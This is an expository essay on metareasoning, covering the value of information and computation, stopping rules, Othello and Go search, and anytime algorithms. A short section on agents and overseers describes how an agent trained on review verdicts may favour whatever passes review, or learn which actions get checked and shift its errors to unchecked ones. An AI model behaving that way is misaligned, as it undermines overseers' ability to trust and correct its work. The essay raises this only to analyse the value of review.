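# How agents and their overseers should spend limited thinking time

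## What does it mean to choose how much to think?

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, especially choosing what to think about and when to stop. Any thinker with limited time has to make that choice, whether it is a person, a chess program or an AI system doing tasks online. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1950s, mostly by weighing the time a step of thought takes against how much it might improve the thinker's action. The same approach applies to a person who supervises AI systems and can check only some of what they do.

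### An umbrella and a train

In a standard example, which appears with these figures in the essay *The Value of Information in War*, a commuter in a $500 suit has to decide whether to buy an umbrella on a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain. Suppose the umbrella costs $20 and the shop is next to the station. Without an umbrella, the commuter has a 10% chance of ruining the suit, an expected loss of $50. The umbrella costs only $20, so on these figures alone the commuter should buy it.

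The commuter also has a rain radar map open on a phone, with everything needed for a better guess already on the screen. But working out whether the rain will reach the office by nine would take several minutes, and the train is about to leave.

An agent makes choices at two levels. At the object level, it chooses what to do in the world, such as whether to take an umbrella. At the meta level, it chooses what to think about before acting, such as whether to study the map. According to the introductory chapter *Metareasoning*, the most basic meta-level decision is whether to act or keep thinking.

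Expected utility is the usual measure for choices at the object level. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person choosing (dollars are good enough here), and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices obey a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing this average. The probabilities are the chooser's own, so a commuter who buys the umbrella has not made a mistake if it doesn't rain.

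In 1966 Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, gave a general way to work out what it is worth to know something before making a decision, which he called information value theory. If a perfectly reliable friend tells the commuter whether it will rain, the commuter spends the $20 only when the friend predicts rain, which happens one time in ten. Average spending falls from $20 to $2, so the friend's prediction is worth $18. This is the value of perfect information, or what it would be worth to learn the true outcome of every option before choosing. Studying the radar map cannot be worth more than $18, and it is actually worth less because it tends to tell the commuter only that it probably won't rain.

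The friend's word is worth $18 only because it might change what the commuter does, so being unsure is not by itself a reason to think harder. If the shop were shut, the friend's word would be worth nothing, however much the commuter wanted to know. If umbrellas cost 50 cents, it would be worth 45 cents, even though the weather would be just as uncertain.

The commuter should weigh the value of looking at the map against its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of those minutes. If studying the map means missing the train and forfeiting a $40 appointment, the commuter should buy the umbrella and board without looking at the map. If the next train leaves in four minutes anyway, the commuter gives up almost nothing by studying it.

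### Why nobody can think of everything

Applying Howard's idea to the map is odd because the commuter who squints at it already has the data, whereas the friend brings news. The classical theory of rational choice doesn't allow for learning by thought alone. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with a bet on a remote digit of π, an example that the philosopher Ian Hacking later took up. The digit follows logically from things the bettor already knows, and Savage's postulates imply that people should act on all the logical implications of what they know. So the bettor ought to compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could include the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

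A thinker who tried to work out every implication would never act. In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) points out that many things follow from anything, and most of them are useless. Icard quotes Alan Turing, who observed in 1950 that a logical system permits a very large number of valid next steps at every stage, and that choosing well among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner". In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) describe a chess program that works everything out and always finds the correct move, but can overrun the time available by a factor of 10<sup>50</sup>. Resolving to think only about what is relevant doesn't help much, because finding out what is relevant also takes thought.

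Icard proposes treating one's own computations like actions in the world. A computation is any single step of thinking that uses time or other resources and may change which action looks best. "Work out the digit" therefore becomes an option alongside "take the bet", with its own resource use and an uncertain result. Until the bettor has done the calculation, they give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten, as they would for a fact about the world they hadn't yet observed. This departs from classical theory, which requires probabilities of zero or one because logic already settles the digit. Any account that weighs the benefits of thinking against the resources it uses has to make a similar departure.

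### From Simon to Russell and Wefald

In 1955, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made thinkers' limits a subject of study. He observed that decision theory defines rational action for a mind with unbounded resources, which people don't have. The study of choice under real limits is called bounded rationality, a term he coined. In his best-known model, satisficing, a person sets an aspiration level in advance, looks at options until one meets it, and takes that one. Someone who takes the first decent flat they find below a set rent is satisficing.

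This explains how someone can stop, but not where they should set the aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that researchers calculated the best level for certain problems, but say this work produced no general framework for how a limited thinker should reason. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, complains that AI researchers took "good enough" as permission to drop decision theory altogether. He warns that the systems they built may fall far short of what a more careful analysis could achieve, which matters a great deal if the system is advising a doctor.

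The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. Type I rationality means following the axioms of decision theory, however much time or effort the reasoning takes. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". (Horvitz traces the distinction to a 1952 paper, while Russell and Subramanian quote the definition from a 1971 paper.) By the Type II standard, a chess player who makes a decent move with ten seconds on the clock has done the right thing, even if another hour of thought would have turned up a better one.

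Good's definition sets a goal but gives no way to value a particular thought. James Matheson used Howard's work to do that. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits Matheson's 1968 paper with observing that the meta-level problem is itself a decision problem and can be analyzed with the same methods as any other. Matheson compared ways of analyzing a decision, such as running a random simulation, by combining the decision's stakes with a model of what each analysis was likely to show. Good independently reached the same idea that year for chess, where a computation means examining one more position in the tree of possible moves.

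Interest revived in the 1980s, when AI researchers began to build systems for settings where delay could hurt someone. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz argued that a theory of rationality should account for the drawbacks of inference itself. He distinguished how much a piece of reasoning helps solve the problem from the drawbacks of carrying it out. These include delay and the trouble a physician has when a program's recommendation comes with a rationale nobody can follow. When these drawbacks are counted, a crude rule of thumb can be a more rational choice than a complete analysis.

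Two years later Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, worked through a case in which taking longer to think could be dangerous. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. If doctors put her on a ventilator needlessly, weaning her off it may take a long time, and meanwhile she runs a high risk of dying of complications such as pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and they wait, her heart may stop. A computer can work out the probability of respiratory failure from a large model of intensive-care physiology, and the doctors should treat her if that probability is above a certain threshold. But the calculation takes time, and she may die before it finishes.

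Their program therefore has to judge whether to finish its calculation. Before it finishes, it has a range of estimates for the final probability. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, finishing would not change the recommendation, and the program should give it now. If the range straddles the threshold, more computing might change the treatment, and the program has to weigh that chance against the harm the delay may do to her. Like the bettor with the digit of π, the program is uncertain about what it would conclude after more calculation, but it uses that uncertainty to decide whether to continue. Horvitz and colleagues called the net gain from continuing the expected value of computation, which is how much better the final action is likely to be, minus the harm from the delay.

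The ventilator case involves only one question. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered several questions that compete for the same thinking time. In their example, objects arrive on a conveyor belt at irregular intervals, and a robot must classify each one and react before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyzes an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but when three objects come at once, time spent on one is unavailable for the other two. Dean and Boddy called the problem of deciding what to think about when "deliberation scheduling". Their solution uses anytime algorithms, procedures that always have an answer ready and improve it as they run. They also assumed that the scheduling itself takes almost no time, which they thought reasonable as long as the belt is not too crowded.

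In work published between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as a sequence of decisions. After each computation, the thinker chooses whether to act or compute something else, and what seems worth computing next depends on the last result. In a game, for example, a second look at an unpromising line of play may show that it deserves much more analysis. Hay and colleagues single out Russell and Wefald's explicit model of what each computation might return, which the two used to guide a program's search in the board game Othello. By 1991 they were also looking for the best program that a given machine can run, rather than the best deliberation for a single decision. They called this property bounded optimality.

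### Language models, agents and overseers

The agents in this early work were mostly search programs and programs that gave medical advice using hand-built models of medicine. Now the agent is often a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This makes the amount of thinking unusually easy to measure. Developers count and price it in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word, and they can set a reasoning budget, a limit on how many tokens the model may use for reasoning. Within that limit, the model's own tendencies determine how it uses the tokens.

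An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, here usually a language model with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose an agent told to free up space on a company's server finds a large folder of what look like old logs. It can delete the folder now, or it can first spend two thousand tokens working out whether any program still reads from it. Whether to delete the folder is the object-level choice, and whether to spend the tokens is the meta-level choice. Unlike the commuter with one map, the agent could run any of hundreds of checks, such as looking for a backup, rereading its instructions or asking somebody. It can't run them all for every folder and still finish the job.

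None of this requires the agent to calculate expected utility. The theory describes a good division of effort, and training may or may not produce habits that come close to it.

The overseer is the person or system responsible for checking what an agent does and stopping it if necessary. Suppose the overseer is an engineer with one free hour and a log of four hundred actions that the agent proposes to take. The object-level choice is whether to allow each action, and the meta-level choice is which actions to review. Like a computation by the agent, a review takes time and is useful only if it might change what happens. Its value is the harm it is expected to prevent, minus the value of the reviewer's time. For example, reviewing a deletion that has already happened and can't be undone won't change the outcome of that deletion.

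The engineer faces the same problem as the conveyor-belt robot, because time spent on one action leaves less for the others. Suppose one proposed deletion has a 2% chance of destroying data worth $10,000, and one draft report has a 30% chance of containing a $50 error. The expected harm is $200 for the deletion and $15 for the report. If a review would catch either problem and takes equally long, the engineer should review the deletion first, even though the report is far more likely to be wrong.

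In a late chapter of his 1990 dissertation, Horvitz had already extended the method from limits on a computer's time to the cognitive limits of the people who use its advice. He looked for ways to simplify the machine's reasoning so that they could follow it. The scarce resource in that case is a person's attention, as it is for the engineer.

The parallel fails in one important respect, because checking an agent's work may change how the agent acts. Studying the map doesn't change whether it rains, and computing a digit of π doesn't change the digit. The agent doesn't need to be cunning to respond to review. If the engineer's verdicts feed back into training, then training favors whatever passes review, which will be good work where the engineer can recognize good work but may be something else where the engineer can't. An agent may also learn, from its instructions or from experience, that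 deletions get reviewed and reports never do. Reviewing can therefore affect the cases that nobody checks, either by making the agent more careful there or by shifting its mistakes to the reports. An engineer who counts only the harm prevented in the case under review will undervalue reviewing if the agent becomes more careful elsewhere, and overvalue it if the mistakes merely move.

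## How is the value of a computation worked out?

Howard's method measures the value of a piece of news, such as the friend's forecast, by how much it would improve the commuter's choice. A step of thought is harder to value because its worth depends on what the thinker does next. Hay and colleagues stated this problem formally and called it the metalevel decision problem.

A thinker must choose one of several options. Before choosing, it can run computations, each of which returns a result and lowers its utility by a fixed amount c. The results so far make up the state of the problem. In each state, the thinker's estimate for an option is that option's expected utility given those results. The thinker can either run another computation, which adds a result, or stop and take the option with the highest estimate.

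A policy is a complete plan for doing this. For every list of results that might turn up, it specifies either a computation to run or the decision to stop. The value of a policy is

E[highest estimate at stopping − c × N],

where N is the number of computations and E means the average over everything they might return. N varies from run to run, since a policy can stop early after a clear result and carry on after a confusing one. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

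*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) restates the problem for search programs in general. It explicitly excludes cases where a step of thinking has value in itself or changes the world. The ventilator patient fits only to the extent that a penalty for each step can represent the danger of delay.

### From one simulation to twenty-two

Suppose one option is certain to be worth 0.5. The other is untried, and is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The thinker can simulate the untried option, and each simulation succeeds at the option's true rate. After n simulations with s successes, the untried option's estimated value is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Before any simulations, this is 1/2, so the two options tie.

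Half the time, the first simulation succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3, and the thinker takes the untried option. Otherwise, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the thinker takes the certain 1/2. The expected payoff is the average of 2/3 and 1/2, which is 7/12. Choosing straight away gives 1/2, so the simulation is worth 1/12 − c.

Later simulations tend to be worth less because each one moves the estimate less. After n simulations, one more can raise the expected payoff by at most 1/(4(n + 3)), and only if the options still tie. Suppose each simulation subtracts c = 0.01 from the payoff. After 22 simulations, the maximum gain from another has dropped to 0.01, so it can't add more than it subtracts. A longer series can't either, because the thinker could drop its last simulation without losing anything, then the one before, and so on back to the first. The optimal policy therefore runs at most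 22 simulations. Hay and colleagues prove that the cap is λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 in general, where λ is the payoff of the known option.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too soon

The figure of 1/12 is for a thinker that simulates once and then chooses. Under a myopic policy, the thinker values every computation this way, as if it were the last one allowed, and stops when none is worth the time it takes.

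Now suppose the known option is worth 0.7. One simulated success raises the estimate for the untried option only to 2/3, and a failure lowers it. The thinker takes the known option either way, so a single simulation appears to have no value, however little time it takes, and the myopic policy runs none.

Two successes, however, would raise the estimate to 3/4. An agent could plan to simulate once, stop after a failure, and simulate again after a success. The chance of two successes is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, and in that case switching to the untried option gains 0.05, so the plan gains 1/60 on average. It always runs one simulation and half the time runs another, which subtracts 1.5c on average, so the plan is worthwhile when c is below 1/90, or about 0.011.

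At c = 0.01, the plan's net gain is only about 0.0017. But after two successes a third simulation is also worth running, and adding it to the plan raises the net gain to about 0.0067. The myopic policy never runs the first simulation. If it were given a first success, though, it would run the second, which would then be worth 0.033.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information need not have diminishing returns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains that, with a finite number of actions, each action worth considering is best over a whole region of beliefs. A little information may leave the thinker's beliefs in the same region, so the best action stays the same. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, show that a thinker with many identical options and a limited number of measurements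 often does better to ignore some options completely than to measure them all equally, because a few measurements of each may not change any decision.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city counts as a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard counts as a loss of 20. Each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage, so the expected loss from not evacuating is 2, and the manager evacuates by default. If one weather simulation shows the city escaping serious damage, the chance falls to 5% and the expected loss to 1, which only ties with evacuating. A second such result lowers the expected loss to 0.67, which makes not evacuating the better choice. A myopic manager, who looks only one simulation ahead, would therefore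 see no value in the first simulation of any city.

The myopic policy's only mistake about stopping is to stop too early. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it continues, the optimal policy continues too. The myopic policy continues only if computing once and then stopping beats stopping now, and the optimal policy does at least as well as that plan. But the optimal policy sometimes continues when the myopic policy stops, as the option paying 0.7 shows. They also prove that stopping is optimal if the myopic policy would stop now and in every state the thinker could reach from here. With the known option at 0.7 and c at 0.01, the myopic policy would stop at the start but continue after a success, so this result doesn't apply.

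Designers still use the one-step rule because it takes little computation. *DeepJEPA* (2026), for example, describes a world model, a system that predicts the results of an action so that a planner can compare actions. The model refines each prediction up to four times, stopping earlier if the gain it predicts from the next refinement does not exceed a threshold.

### The rule at work in Othello

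Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the one-step rule to decide which positions a game program should examine. They acknowledged that valuing a step as if it were the last is "untenable in general". Suppose the best move so far has an estimated value of α, and the program is considering a computation about some other move. The expected benefit of the computation is

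∫<sub>α</sub><sup>∞</sup> p(x)(x − α) dx,

where p(x) describes how likely the computation is to leave the other move with a value of x. Values below α contribute nothing because the program would still play its current favorite. In the first example α is 1/2 and the simulation has an even chance of producing an estimate of 2/3, so the formula gives 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2), the same 1/12 as before. A computation about the favorite itself is useful only if it might bring the favorite below the runner-up.

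To get a computation's net value, the program subtracts the loss caused by the delay. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999) summarizes the assumptions behind this step in Russell and Wefald's 1991 book. One is that the loss depends only on how long the computation lasts, not on the action that follows. The program runs the computation with the highest net value, updates its estimates and repeats. When no computation has a positive net value, it makes the move that now looks best.

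The program also needs p(x), which it gets from statistics on how the values of Othello positions shift when it looks one move further. It can skip many positions without working out the integral. If no change in a position's value could alter which move looks best at the top of the tree, examining that position has no value.

Russell and Wefald's program played against one that used alpha-beta search, the standard method for two-player games, which looks ahead to a fixed depth and skips lines of play that can't affect the result. Both programs judged positions with the same evaluation function, and Russell and Wefald's won soundly while examining far fewer positions. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell (1990) reports results for a refined version that can examine a position's possible continuations one at a time. It tied 8–8 against alpha-beta search at depth 2,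 examining 9,280 positions while its opponent examined 44,866. At depth 6 it won 6–2, examining about 76,000 positions while its opponent examined 4.6 million, roughly 60 times as many.

Eight games are too few to say much about playing strength, but the difference in positions examined is too large to be luck. That difference doesn't show that the program was faster, though. In *Rational partial state-graph search*, Frank points out that the original version could do better for a given number of positions without doing better for a given amount of computing time, since choosing the positions also takes time. Frank also notes that the one-step rule limited how far the program could search. The program had to stop once examining any single position could no longer change its choice of move, even if examining two together could have.

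### How long can it be right to think?

The value of perfect information limits how much thinking is worthwhile on average. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the utility subtracted for each computation. A policy that averaged more would do worse than stopping immediately, because it would lose more utility to computation than even complete knowledge could add.

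In the example with the known option at 0.5, simulations can at most reveal the untried option's true success rate. Learning that rate would raise the expected payoff from 1/2 to 5/8, so it is worth 1/8. At c = 0.01, the optimal policy therefore averages no more than 12.5 simulations, although a single run may take up to 22.

Some problems have no such cap on a single run. Suppose that the known option pays 1/2 and the untried option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds that the rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them, so all that matters is how far successes lead or trail failures. If a simulation costs 0.006, the best policy is to stop when the lead or deficit reaches two. But a success and a failure cancel out and return the thinker to where it started. Whatever the true rate, two simulations disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3,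 or 4/9. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3 for this probability, which doesn't affect their point.)

The thinker eventually stops with probability one, after an average of 3.6 simulations. But about three runs in 10,000 go past twenty, and there is no upper limit on how many simulations a run can take.

This example shows that a rational thinker can lose more by deliberating than the decision is worth. Learning the true rate would be worth 1/12 at the start, or about 0.083, while fourteen simulations reduce the payoff by 0.084. About one run in 130 includes at least fourteen simulations. The thinker is still acting rationally in those runs, because it can't recover what it has already lost, and each time the results cancel out it faces exactly the problem it had at the start, when simulating was worthwhile.

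### Why no fixed ranking works

Scoring each possible computation using only the option it concerns, then running the one with the highest score, works for one well-known family of problems. In the 1970s John Gittins proved this for a gambler who chooses repeatedly among independent slot machines and discounts future winnings at a constant rate. The gambler can maximize expected discounted winnings by calculating an index for each machine from that machine's record alone and always playing the machine with the highest index.

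Hay and colleagues show with three options that the metalevel problem has no such index. Option A is equally likely to pay −1.5 or 1.5. Option B is equally likely to pay 0.25 or 1.75. Option C pays a known amount. For 0.2 the thinker can find out exactly what A pays, and for another 0.2 what B pays. These are the expected payoffs, after costs, if the thinker goes on to make the best choices:

| What C pays | Look at A first | Look at B first | Take B without looking |
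|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.0125 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1375 | 1.20 | 1 |

If C is worth 0, the thinker should look at A first. It takes A if A is worth 1.5, and otherwise takes B, which is worth 1 on average, without looking at it. If C is worth 1, the thinker should look at B first, because C is now a good fallback if B is worth only 0.25. The order switches when C is worth 0.4. Nothing about A or B has changed, so scores that depended only on A and B could not have changed order.

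The trouble here arises because the thinker can take an option without looking at it. If the thinker had to look at B before taking it, starting with A when C yields 0 would be worth only 0.95, and B would come first in both rows. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman gave an optimal index rule for that stricter problem, called Pandora's box. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the best policy becomes NP-hard when looking is optional, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also give an efficient method that gets as close to the best expected payoff as desired.

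Hay and colleagues prove that the values of a known option that make more computing worthwhile form a single unbroken range, which includes the estimated value of the thinker's current favorite. So if computing isn't worthwhile when the known option ties with that favorite, it isn't worthwhile at any other value.

### Slot machines and simulations

From 2006, programs that played the board game Go chose their simulations with a rule for deciding which slot machine to play. The rule, UCB1, adds a bonus to each machine's average payout and picks the machine with the highest total. The bonus is larger for machines the gambler has rarely tried. The Go method, UCT, applies the same rule at every branch point in the tree of possible moves.

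A gambler has a reason to avoid slot machines that look poor, because he loses money on every bad pull. But a simulated loss is no worse for a Go program than a simulated win, so the program should choose simulations only for their chance of changing its move. For example, a gambler may do well to keep playing a machine known to pay 0.5, but a program learns nothing by simulating an option whose value it already knows. Hay and colleagues conclude that UCB1, a rule for the gambler's problem, steers simulations too far away from options with low estimates. UCB1 also has no rule for when to stop, because its designers assumed that the gambler would keep playing forever.

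Tuisov derives UCT from the value of a computation through a series of approximations. One is to check only whether a simulation would change the preferred branch at each point in the tree, rather than the program's final move. Another replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each branch's value. These shortcuts make UCT fast, but they leave out the size of the differences between moves and the chance that a discovery deep in the tree will affect the choice at the top.

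Tuisov proves that another shortcut, running whichever computation reduces uncertainty most, can go wrong by any factor. Suppose an agent must answer two questions about a folder on a server. The first is which of two equally likely teams created it, and a wrong answer means a $1 correction to a label. The second is whether any program still uses it. There is a 10% chance that one does, and a wrong answer costs $100. Answering the first question yields one bit of information, and answering the second yields only about half a bit. But the first answer saves 50 cents on average, and the second saves $10. Reducing uncertainty is exactly the right goal for a forecaster scored on the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, but most decisions aren't scored that way.

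### Better approximations

Tuisov observes that working out the exact value of a computation is generally as hard as the original search problem. Practical methods therefore try to look more than one step ahead without considering every possible sequence.

The blinkered policy of Hay and colleagues considers series of computations of any length, as long as each series concerns a single option. For each option, it calculates how much the thinker could gain by studying only that option and then choosing between it and the best of the rest. This divides one large problem into a small problem for each option. The policy finds the plan with two successes that the myopic policy misses when the known option is worth 0.7. It can still undervalue plans that involve studying more than one option. In the three-option example with C at 0, it values looking at B first at only 0.80 because it leaves out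 the later look at A, but it still picks the right first look in both rows of the table.

Hay and colleagues compared policies on a problem with 25 options like the untried one above, varying the penalty per simulation over a wide range. They measured how far each policy's choice fell short of the best option, then added the total penalty for its simulations. The blinkered policy did clearly better than all the others. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. UCB1 chose its simulations poorly even when the researchers gave it a good stopping rule.

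These calculations need a starting probability for each option's success rate, and a Go program has none. For such cases, Hay and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the value of further simulations. They multiply the most the agent could gain from switching options by a limit on the chance that the simulations would make it switch. That chance falls exponentially as the gap between the options grows and the agent runs more simulations.

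They tested this in Pachi, a strong Go program, on a small 9×9 board. The modified program used the new rule to choose among its possible moves, kept UCT for positions deeper in the tree, and saved unused simulations for later moves. It won 64% of its games against the UCT version when each had 10,000 simulations per move. Its advantage was smaller with far fewer simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves, and with far more, because the saved simulations helped little on later moves.

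In Bayesian metalevel policy search, a method from Callaway and colleagues, a program learns from practice to estimate the value of a computation. The benefit of thinking optimally lies between the benefit of a single computation and the value of perfect information. To estimate a computation's value, the program takes a weighted average of these two quantities and a third, the value of perfect information about only the things the computation bears on. It then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost. The program tries different weights on practice problems and keeps those that give the best results.

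The myopic policy's failures help explain the weights. The researchers found the weights that best matched the true value of computation on a task where the thinker had to decide how long to gather evidence before predicting one of two outcomes. When each computation carried a penalty of 0.001, perfect information got a weight of 0.76 and a single computation 0.46. When the penalty was 0.1, perfect information got no weight and the formula reduced to the myopic one, since planning for only one computation loses nothing when a second would not be worth the penalty.

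On that task, the learned policy came within about 5% of the optimal policy at every penalty for computing, and did 20% better than the myopic policy on average. The researchers also tested it on choosing among two to five options and on planning a path through a tree of unknown rewards. The scores below are average payoffs minus the penalties for computing, and the planning scores are per step.

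| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | too slow to compute for large trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| Learned by Callaway and colleagues | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 | not tested |
| Always compute to the limit | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy does slightly better than the learned policy at choosing between options, where each computation concerns one option. The learned policy does better at planning, where a reward at one point affects every path through that point. Always computing to the limit does worst on both tasks, and on planning it loses far more than the thinker could have lost by picking a path at random.

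Callaway and colleagues then gave the tornado manager a fixed 24 hours of computer time. Their policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities, and its advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10. Choosing each simulation took a few milliseconds, while running one took at least 15 minutes, so the time spent choosing hardly mattered.

In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay started from the game-search algorithm UCT and used reinforcement learning to improve it. The learned policies beat UCT at the board game Hex when the program could run only a few computations, which is when choosing them well matters most.

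All these methods rely on the thinker's model of what its computations might show. Callaway and colleagues assume that this model is exact, and Tuisov warns that a wrong one can put computations in the wrong order. If the tornado manager's model gave a city no chance of serious damage, every simulation of that city would have a calculated value of zero, so the manager would never run one that could reveal the error.

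## When should a thinker stop and act?

The methods above choose computations one at a time. But a thinker often runs a single procedure that picks its own steps, so the only meta-level decision left is when to stop it. Suppose a program plans delivery routes by starting with a rough route and repeatedly replacing parts of it with shorter ones. A dispatcher can stop the program after a second and get a usable route, or wait an hour for one that is at least as short. The program is an anytime algorithm, the kind Dean and Boddy used for the conveyor-belt robot. Horvitz developed essentially the same idea and called it "flexible computation".

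The dispatcher needs to know how quickly the routes tend to improve. A performance profile records how good an algorithm's answer tends to be after a given running time, and designers usually compile it by running the algorithm on many sample problems. The measure of quality depends on the task. In *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, Zilberstein (1994) distinguishes among the probability that an answer is right, its closeness to the exact answer, and its level of detail.

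### The best time to stop

A good route is worth less if the vans have to wait for it. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) describes this with a time-dependent utility function, U(q, t), which gives the value of an answer of quality q at time t. In many problems, U is the value of the answer itself minus the loss caused by the delay.

Suppose that after t seconds the quality of the route is 1 − e<sup>−t/10</sup>, where 1 is perfect. A perfect route is worth 100, and each second of delay costs 1. The net value of stopping after t seconds is

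100(1 − e<sup>−t/10</sup>) − t.

At time t, the route gains value at 10e<sup>−t/10</sup> per second. This rate starts at 10 and falls steadily. The dispatcher should stop the program when the rate reaches 1, which happens after 10 ln 10 seconds, or about 23. The quality is then 0.9, so the route is worth 90 and the net value is about 67. Raising the quality to 0.99 would take another 23 seconds and add only 9 to the route's value.

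If each second costs c instead, the best stopping time is 10 ln(10/c):

| Cost of each second | Best stopping time | Quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 seconds | 0.99 | 94 |
| 1 | 23 seconds | 0.90 | 67 |
| 2 | 16 seconds | 0.80 | 48 |
| 5 | 7 seconds | 0.50 | 15 |
| 10 or more | act at once | 0 | 0 |

The program should stop about 7 seconds earlier each time the cost of delay doubles, and about 7 seconds later each time the value of a perfect route doubles. Even if a perfect route were a thousand times as valuable, the program should run only 69 seconds longer, because on this profile there is soon almost nothing left to improve. A profile that rose more slowly would justify a much longer wait.

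The dispatcher can be somewhat wrong about the timing without losing much. With a delay penalty of 1 per second, stopping ten seconds late loses about 4 overall, and stopping ten seconds early loses about 7. A hard deadline would change this, since a route that arrives after the vans have left is useless.

### Algorithms that need their running time in advance

The route program is an interruptible algorithm, so the dispatcher can stop it without warning and still get an answer. A contract algorithm needs its running time set in advance, and may have nothing to return if someone stops it sooner. For example, a route planner might divide the city into districts and plan each one in turn, using smaller districts when it has more time. If it is stopped halfway through, half the city has no route. In *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002)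 note that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain, although interruptible ones are useful in more situations.

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The program runs the contract algorithm for 1 second, then starts it again with 2 seconds, then 4, 8, and so on. If someone interrupts, it returns the answer from the last run it finished.

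The runs end after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends. Just before 15 seconds, the program has spent almost 8 seconds on a run that has not yet produced an answer, and its best answer comes from the 4-second run. With advance notice, the contract algorithm could have run for all 15 seconds, which is 3.75 times as long. Just before 31 seconds the ratio is 31/8, or 3.875, and it approaches 4 with each further run but never reaches it. At these worst moments, about half the time has gone into the unfinished run, a quarter into the run that produced the best answer, and a quarter into the shorter runs before it.

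Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for b = 3 or b = 1.5. The ratio rises with faster growth because more time goes into the unfinished run, and with slower growth because more goes into runs that a later one replaces. Bernstein and colleagues credit Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing with proving in 1999 that no sequence of runs on a single processor can beat 4, even if the growth rate varies. Bernstein and colleagues prove that parallel processors lower the best ratio, to about 2.6 with two processors and 1.4 with ten.

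The factor of four applies to time, and the resulting loss of quality depends on the profile. If the contract algorithm has the profile in the earlier example, an interruption just before 15 seconds yields a quality of 0.33 instead of 0.78. An interruption just before 63 seconds yields 0.80 instead of 0.998.

If the program has a forecast of when it will be interrupted, it can adjust the length of its first run so that a later run ends exactly at the predicted moment (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2023). That run takes up half the elapsed time, so the ratio is 2. But if the interruption comes an instant early, the run is unfinished and the ratio is back to almost 4. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that every schedule with the best ratios in both cases has this weakness. It also considers a forecast that gives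 probabilities for many possible times. The program can then average a ratio of about 2.77 if the probabilities are right, and it never does worse than 4 if they are wrong.

### Dividing time between modules

Russell and Zilberstein wanted the doubling method for systems of several modules, where each module's output is the next one's input. A repair system, for example, diagnoses a fault and then plans the repair. The easiest approach is to divide a known total time between the two steps, which makes the whole system a contract algorithm, and then use doubling to make it interruptible.

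Zilberstein works through a case with two modules whose qualities after t seconds are 1 − e<sup>−λ₁t</sup> and 1 − e<sup>−λ₂t</sup>, and takes the quality of the whole to be their sum. At the best division, one more second would add as much to the diagnosis as to the repair plan, since otherwise the system could gain by moving time from one to the other. Out of a total of t seconds, the first module should therefore get

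(ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

Suppose diagnosis improves twice as fast as repair planning, with λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.1. With 30 seconds available, diagnosis should get about 12 and planning about 18. With only 5 seconds, diagnosis should get 4, and with less than about 3.5, it should get all the time. This is because the first few seconds of diagnosis are the most productive, but its improvements run out sooner than those of planning.

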